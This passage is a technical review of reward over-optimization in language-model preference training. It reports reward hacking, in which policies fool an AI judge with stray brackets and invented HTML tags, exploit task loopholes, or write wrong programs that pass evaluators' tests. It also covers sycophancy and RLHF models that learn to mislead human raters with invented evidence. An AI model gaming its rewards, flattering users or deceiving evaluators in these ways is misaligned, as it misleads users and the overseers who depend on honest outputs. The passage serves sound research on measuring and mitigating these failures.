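If a penalty mainly determines when a run stops, the right stopping point depends on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

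Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a scaling law in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick from up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached.

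Their theory treats answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt, then

gold gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, applies because a policy close to the initial one can't concentrate on the best answers. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. A policy can at best pick the top answer among those the data cover, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows roughly with √(2 log m).

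Once K exceeds log(pM), extra KL divergence brings no further gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. The achievable gain grows slowly as data is added. If every answer were relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would roughly double the recommended budget and raise the achievable gain by about 40 per cent.

The limit holds for any algorithm, as long as the policy learns about quality only from the comparisons. A reward model's gradient is computed from the same data as its score, so in this theory access to the gradient can't raise the limit and could only change how quickly a policy reaches it.

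The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they reverse. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and a policy that raises this estimate raises the expected gold reward by the same amount. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy gives confident but wrong scores to answers poorly covered by the comparisons, as real networks often do.

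With the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, while one in √M explained 80.3 per cent. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact √log M form. Results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of samples that imitates the optimal KL-penalized policy. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, and list both as future work.

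New comparisons can also be collected from the policy's outputs as it changes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a PPO run of total distance d into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh data, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the reward at 28 nats from 0.79 to 1.89. This projection from the fitted curve assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

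### The best possible gain for a given distance

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose estimates of the best achievable reward came up earlier, derived an exact formula for it in May 2026. For the optimal penalized policy π*, the logarithm of π*/π₀ equals r/λ minus a constant. Averaging this under π* and under π₀, and subtracting one result from the other, gives

E_π*[r] − E_π₀[r] = λ · [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)]

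The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. When rewards are normally distributed, both terms in the brackets equal σ²/(2λ²), and the gain is σ²/λ, which is exactly σ√(2·KL). In this special case, reward grows with the square root of KL divergence, and the gain matches the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for normal rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result disproves the earlier belief in square-root growth. That claim is too strong if it means the square root is always wrong.

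A second formula applies when the policy optimizes one reward (the proxy) and the developer cares about another (the gold reward). The gain in gold reward equals the covariance between the gold reward and exp(proxy/λ), divided by the average of exp(proxy/λ), with both computed over the initial model's answers. For example, suppose 20 per cent of answers score 1 on both rewards, one in 10,000 scores 5 on the proxy and −3 on the gold, and the rest score 0 on both.

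| KL price λ | Share of the overrated answer | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −1.15 |

The gold reward nearly doubles, then collapses when the KL penalty coefficient is halved again. The calculation needs only the initial model's answers and their proxy and gold scores, so a developer with some gold labels could run it before training.

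Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top answer. Aminian and colleagues found that this reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

### Steering towards flatter rewards

A penalty holds the policy back everywhere, including in places where the reward model is right. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, takes a different approach and steers the policy towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. It does so by maximizing

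expected reward − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the second term. The gradient here is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and estimated from sampled answers and their scores. It is not the reward model's input gradient, so the method remains a score-function method. To apply it, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again. The difference between the two results tells the algorithm how to reach flatter ground.

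At a sharp peak in the proxy reward, two very similar answers get very different scores. If people would judge the answers about equally good, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that settles on a broad, flat maximum should therefore encounter fewer such errors. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a way to measure the distance between two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that neither assumption fits text well.

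In the main test, GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the finished policies, so it served as the gold reward. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
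| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty did better here than Gao and colleagues' result would predict. All of these runs used early stopping, so a penalty that only imitated early stopping should have added nothing, but the KL penalty added 8.6 percentage points for the largest model. The comparison slightly favours the regularized runs, because the researchers tuned the strength of each regularizer and had no equivalent setting to tune in the unregularized runs. Still, the result is a reason to take the earlier caveat about hyperparameters seriously.

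Another experiment suggests that the path a policy takes in training can change its gold reward at a given KL divergence, even when every method learns from scores alone. On the Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold, Ackermann and colleagues regularly reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. No fixed penalty matched its gold reward at the same KL divergence, even though resetting the penalty has the same theoretical optimum as weakening it.

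The most severe exploitation in the paper occurred when a small language model served as judge. The judge was given each maths problem with its correct answer and graded the policy's solution from 1 to 5. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Its accuracy reached 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with gradient regularization. In other runs, a smaller policy fooled the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. These policies sampled their tokens and had no access to the judge's gradient.

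A test of gradient regularization by other researchers was less favourable. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems that contained a deliberate loophole, and measured its true reward on versions without the loophole. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularization and 0.19 without it. After two passes, the true reward was zero in both cases, so regularization had only delayed the collapse.

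The paper's own method uses a few supervised steps on clean data to identify trusted directions for changing the weights, then discards the part of each later update that falls outside those directions. It kept the true reward between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The paper is a preliminary workshop study of one model and one kind of loophole, and its method needs clean examples, which the other methods did not use. The failure of gradient regularization is still plausible, because a loophole that works on every problem need not be a sharp peak, and Ackermann and colleagues had warned that their method might favour maxima that are flat but wrong.

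## Longer answers and heavier formatting

Almost any batch of answers includes some longer ones, so training on reward-model scores can favour length from the first update, whereas a rare exploit may not appear in early batches.

Suppose one parameter sets the policy's average length, and length and reward are measured in standard deviations from their averages for the same prompt. Each answer's expected push on that parameter is then ρ, the correlation between length and reward. If both quantities are roughly normal, the average push over N answers has a standard error of about √((1 + ρ²)/N). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a correlation of 0.72 for one of their reward models and trained on batches of 64 answers. At those values the expected push is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.15, so nearly every update favours longer answers. With the same correlation,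 best-of-16 sampling would pick answers about 1.3 standard deviations longer than average, without any training.

A KL penalty does little to stop answers from getting longer. If lengths are normally distributed, raising the average by k standard deviations can add as little as k²/2 nats of KL divergence, or 2 nats for two standard deviations. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04 points per nat, so an increase of two standard deviations could lower the score by as little as 0.08 points, while the reward in the same experiment rose by 0.82.

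Withholding the reward model's input gradient should hardly delay the padding of answers either. The gradient measures how the reward responds to small changes in the embeddings at existing positions, but a longer answer needs new positions.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies.

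To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers, to estimate how much the reward rose at equal length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
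| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Stack's answers started close to the length limit, so PPO had less to gain by extending them. The WebGPT figure is less certain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The stronger penalty slowed learning in general and the reward rose much less, but length still accounted for about 85 per cent of the gain on WebGPT and 81 per cent on RLCD.

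Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, a quality that short refusals often have. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make the answers longer.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

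where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the model before PPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
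| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Using a token count as the reward worked about as well as using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators could explain at most part of this result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

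The simulated win rate rose along with the proxy, so these runs count as exploitation only if the extra length did not improve the answers.

### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a step or a necessary warning that a shorter one leaves out, and Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate. An evaluation therefore has to separate the effect of length from other differences in quality.

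AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, has a length-controlled version for this purpose. As Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRM*, it adds length to a logistic regression that predicts which answer wins. In simplified form,

log-odds of winning = quality term + c · length difference

The controlled win rate is the win rate predicted when the length difference is zero. In an invented example where the quality term is 0.2 and extra length contributes 0.6, the raw win rate is 69 per cent and the controlled one is 55 per cent.

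This correction can be too strong. If an answer wins because it contains a useful extra step of 40 words, the regression may attribute part of the win to length. If a policy's answers grow while its controlled win rate stays flat, the policy has not improved at a given length, but the extra text may still be worth reading.

Changing the reward model's training data gives a more direct test. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, PPO with the resulting reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, against 257 under standard PPO, and the simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 57 per cent of the time. Much of the length that standard PPO added on Stack was therefore padding.

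On WebGPT, the same balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to chance. The original reward model had apparently learned little besides length from the human ratings. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues found that, in most comparisons, reward models gave the two responses nearly equal scores throughout training, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A small number of easy examples may therefore be enough to teach the bias.

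### Penalties and a separate length head

The simplest remedy is to lower the reward for longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward stopped rising during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but they beat standard PPO's answers in only 44 per cent of comparisons.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out a difficulty with any fixed penalty. The relationship between length and reward changes as the policy's answers change, so a penalty that cancels the bias at the start of training may be too weak or too strong later. Their method, ODIN, deals with length when fitting the reward model instead. The model has two output heads, one for quality and one for length, and the sum of their scores has to predict people's choices. An additional loss shapes the two heads:

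|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

The reward model's training loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the quality score.

The ODIN paper compares methods by their win scores at each average answer length, so that longer answers alone could not make a method look better. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but also lowered the win score. A tighter limit on each PPO update raised the win score by about 2.5 points at equal length, and a length penalty also helped. ODIN did better than either, even though the alternatives had a larger tuning budget. All of these runs learned from sampled tokens and their reward scores alone, so ODIN's improvement came from changing the reward.

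ODIN removes only a correlation with length. If length and quality are truly correlated in the data, the quality head loses some real information about quality. The correlation may also not stay near zero once the policy produces answers that differ from the reward model's training data.

### Exploiting length without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference data without first fitting a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

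r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy to make the preferred answer in each pair score higher. In standard DPO, the answers come from a fixed dataset, so the policy samples nothing during training. No reward model scores the answers either, so there is no input gradient for discrete sampling to block.

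DPO still lengthened answers on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increases were smaller than under PPO, but they show that a policy can learn to write longer answers from preference data alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the rise and fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues had found with explicit reward models. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and its judgments served as the gold reward.

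The win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two algorithms, and its largest model showed little or none. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the results, but so did a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape they had found for best-of-n, so the data don't show which of the two curves direct alignment follows.

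For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Rafailov and colleagues also added a length penalty to DPO. This changed the win rates reached at each KL divergence, but the win rate still declined under heavy optimization, and the researchers write that the length penalty might even make this worse. With strong KL penalties, the length-penalized model also did worse than ordinary DPO, although its win rates were higher after correcting for length.

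Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone predicted the policy's implicit reward, λ log(π/π₀). It predicted the reward best in the smallest model and in runs with the smallest KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features. If so, a tight KL budget may reduce total exploitation while making length a larger part of what the policy learns.

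### How little biased data it takes

Formatting is another readable exploit. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested it with pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the answer with bold text in 89.5 per cent of pairs, counting a tie as half, and the one with emojis in 86.75 per cent. One open reward model favoured bold text in 95.5 per cent of pairs but emojis in only 15 per cent. A policy would therefore learn different formatting from different reward models.

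The researchers then introduced the bias on purpose. They started with 71,600 comparisons that contained no bold text or lists, and added pairs in which only the preferred answer had such formatting.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold answer scores higher | List answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
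| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. The rest of the data contained neither kind of formatting, so nothing in it counteracted that preference. The same hundred pairs might have less effect in a dataset where many of the preferred and rejected answers are formatted.

Best-of-n sampling passed the reward model's bias on to the chosen answers. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, increasing n raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Both shares also rose with the baseline, which appeared unbiased.

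For further training, Zhang and colleagues switched to a language model that rarely used bold text. They compared PPO with two forms of DPO, in which the biased reward model chose the better and worse answers from the policy's own samples. In offline DPO, they collected all the samples at the start, while in iterative DPO they collected new ones after each round. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

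| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

At the start, about one answer in 270 contained bold text. PPO collected 1,024 answers per round, so a typical round would include about four with bold text, enough for the updates to reinforce it. Raising the share from 0.37 to 22.7 per cent can add as little as 0.74 nats of KL divergence. At PPO's initial penalty of 0.01 points per nat, that lowers the reward by less than a hundredth of a point. Iterative DPO and PPO also draw fresh samples, which let the policy build on its earlier changes. Both used bold text far more than offline DPO did, even though Zhang and colleagues gave offline and iterative DPO the same number of reward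 queries.

The length-controlled win rates also rose, so the policies learned more than formatting. However, length control doesn't correct for bold text, which AlpacaEval's judge favours. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, accuracy rose from 76.9 to 80.5 per cent with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6 per cent with PPO. The biased reward may have produced both real improvement and unearned reward in the same run.

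Zhang and colleagues also adapted ODIN's two heads to formatting. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, so many training batches contained none and gave no usable correlation. When the researchers grouped the formatted answers, the preference for bold text fell from 89 to 54.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons. Without the grouping, that accuracy dropped from 98.3 to 84.2 per cent. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

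Both versions need someone to name the feature in advance. RRM, the method Liu and colleagues proposed, is meant to avoid this by adding training comparisons that use answers to other prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than one taken from another prompt, and labels two answers from other prompts as a tie. If one of the tied answers is full of bold text and the other is plain, the reward model learns not to reward bold text by itself. A policy trained with DPO on this reward model's choices reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.5 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5 per cent when the ordinary reward model was used.

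But RRM keeps the original label when both answers fit the prompt, so a reward model can still learn to give extra points for length or bold text in relevant answers only. That rule is consistent with all the added examples, and it applies to the kind of answers a trained policy writes. Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version, which added pairs where a relevant answer beats one borrowed from another prompt. It cut the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

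### Length bias in 2026

Newer reward models no longer all simply prefer long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each maths question they prepared a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer. The wordy answers averaged 477 words, and the other two types averaged between 171 and 184. Since the two correct answers differ mainly in wordiness, a reward model without length bias should score each of them above the incorrect one equally often.

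An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model, did little better than chance with the concise answers but usually chose the wordy ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often ranked a wordy correct answer below a shorter incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

On RewardBench 2, one of the newer models that penalized wordiness still had a positive correlation of 0.27 between length and reward, perhaps because the longer answers there were often better, so correlations alone would have missed the penalty. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the five models' correlations averaged 0.10 in absolute size. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured correlations between 0.55 and 0.72, on different prompts and with groups of eight answers. Even at 0.10, about four batches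 of 64 would push length in the same direction for every one that pushed it the other way, so a long run could still learn the bias, whether toward longer or shorter answers.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes wordy answers from concise ones. On new maths questions, the average correlation among 64 answers fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

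*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights preference comparisons to make reward models less biased. Of the surface features it examined, the difference in word count had the strongest correlation with the weights, at −0.23, but this accounts for only about 5 per cent of their variation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

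A successful correction for length can still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The reward model was one that Fein and colleagues had found to overcorrect for length. With a penalty, answers became shorter, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels.

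Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty shifted the policy from writing longer answers to sounding more confident. Fein and colleagues' results make this plausible, because all five of their reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. But the penalty was severe, at 4 points per 100 tokens. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 100 extra tokens would cancel a quality advantage large enough to win 98 per cent of comparisons. Hedging and explanation both add length, so some of the change may come from the answers being shorter.

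Most tests of such corrections would not detect the problem, because they score a fixed set of answers while the policy moves towards answers that may be rare in that set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward, by training or best-of-n, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

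## Answers that flatter the user

A sycophantic answer agrees with the user or praises them at the expense of accuracy. It might confirm a mistaken calculation, drop a correct answer because the user objected, or call a weak poem moving. Like padding, sycophancy exploits the reward model through readable text, but it is harder to measure than length because whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user believes and on what is true.

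Sycophancy is also the hardest test for Part B, the argument that sampled text is safer because it stays near ordinary text. People often agree with and praise each other in writing, so language models learn to do the same before any reward model is involved. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open families of language models after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the point where preference training usually begins. When a user described their beliefs and asked for a view on a related question, the models sided with the user 80 to 92 per cent of the time. Agreement was not always a fault on these questions, which were matters of opinion, but the models also gave up correct answers to maths and medical questions 51 to 61 per cent of the time when a simulated user pushed back. A KL penalty does very little to discourage answers that the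 initial model already gives this often.

### Reward-model error and rater error

A reward model can overrate flattery for two reasons. For any answer, let q be its real quality, h the score that would predict the raters' choices perfectly, and r the reward model's actual score, all on the same scale. Then

r − q = (r − h) + (h − q)

The difference r − h is reward-model error, where the network mispredicts what raters would choose. The difference h − q is rater error, where the raters themselves favour a worse answer. Because the reward model substitutes for the raters' judgement, a policy exploits it, in the sense used here, only when the policy gains from reward-model error. If the only error is rater error, the reward model is working as intended. New ratings from similar people would rise along with the reward, and a gold reward based on those ratings would show no problem.

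Collecting more comparisons from the same raters can reduce reward-model error, but the reward model also learns their shared biases more accurately. If raters prefer flattering answers, a policy trained on a perfect model of their preferences will learn to flatter them, whichever gradient estimator it uses.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for rater error in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression using these labels correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the human choices set aside for testing, roughly matching the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons.

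All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Even a small reward for agreement can change a policy a lot. If people prefer an agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 0.24 higher than the alternative. Suppose a fifth of the initial model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and these answers earn 0.24 more reward than the rest. With a KL penalty coefficient of λ = 0.1, the optimal policy endorses the mistake 74 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the initial model is only 0.67 nats.

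Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they imagined a user who states it and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

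The 95 per cent figure probably reflects detail as much as flattery, since the bare corrections contained no explanation. The comparison also favoured the sycophantic answers because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under another Anthropic reward model. The researchers describe no such selection for the truthful answers.

Crowd-workers then compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, without internet access. They usually chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model's mistakes here therefore reflect, at least partly, the raters' own mistakes. None of the crowd-workers was the user who held the belief, so those who chose the sycophantic answers did so because they found them persuasive, not because they felt flattered.

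### Forms of sycophancy that grew and shrank

To see what optimization does, Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive a model's comments on a text become when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is how far a model's accuracy shifts when the user suggests that a particular answer is right or wrong.
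- Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model discusses a poem under the wrong poet's name, after the user has misattributed it, without correcting the mistake.

For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among them. They also tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, which was trained with a different reward model.

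| Form | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No fall reported | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in both reinforcement-learning runs. Mimicry fell under best-of-n but rose during the training of Claude 2, although both used the same reward model. The two methods also started from different models and used different prompts, so the result doesn't establish that the optimizer caused the difference. Distance from the initial model may also have mattered, because best-of-32 moves only 2.5 nats away and reinforcement learning can move much further.

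Even where sycophancy fell, it could have fallen further with a better reward model. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the reward model by inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-n with this version consistently produced less sycophantic answers. The reward model could therefore recognize truthful answers better than it did in its ordinary scoring.

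In a harder test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception and chose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer still chose a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time, because none of the samples was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one that was available.

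### How stronger optimization can reverse the trend

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimizing a reward makes a policy endorse false beliefs more often. Let p be the share of the initial model's answers to a prompt that endorse the user's mistake. Under the best policy at KL price λ, that share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over the other answers, and Z is the average over all of them. This is the earlier covariance formula for the gold reward, applied to endorsement instead of quality.

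Under weak optimization, only average scores matter, and sycophancy grows if answers that endorse the user's view score higher on average. As λ falls and optimization strengthens, the highest scores count for more, so a few very persuasive sycophantic answers can outweigh many poor ones. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-n.

This can make a reward model look safer than it is. In a hypothetical example, half of the initial model's answers endorse the user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the endorsing answers score 0.5, and the remaining tenth, which argue their case unusually well, score 3. The endorsing answers therefore average only 0.75.

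| Number of samples | Selected answers that endorse the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 32 | 81% |

A developer who stopped testing at four samples would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy. A similar reversal might explain why mimicry fell under best-of-n but rose during the training of Claude 2, though nobody has tested this.

Part B does help when the initial model almost never endorses a particular mistake, because light optimization then has little to amplify. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of the initial answers endorse the mistake but only about 0.01 when one in a hundred does.

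Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization can amplify a bias but can't create one, and they trace the bias in the reward to the raters. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and sycophancy shifted as a result in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its initial level. This penalty leaves the initial model's sycophancy in place and requires a reliable way to tell when an answer endorses a false belief.

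### More convincing without being more correct

Raters can also approve of bad answers that don't flatter them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the training reward, human approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so readers can see rater error directly.

They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters each, using PPO. One answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

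Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models. They fitted the task-specific one to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different language models. In a pilot study, people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

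For the evaluation, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
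| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become careless.

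Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. In the question task, the trained model's wrong answers included more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

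Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with correctness itself as the reward, which improved correctness and raised evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs much less than the imperfect rewards had. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the reward.

Human approval rose along with the training reward, so most of the failure looks like rater error. These runs would have looked like successes if the gold reward had been new human ratings, but like exploitation if it had been correctness. The experiment can't completely separate rater error from reward-model error, because two simple tests only roughly imitate a human evaluator.

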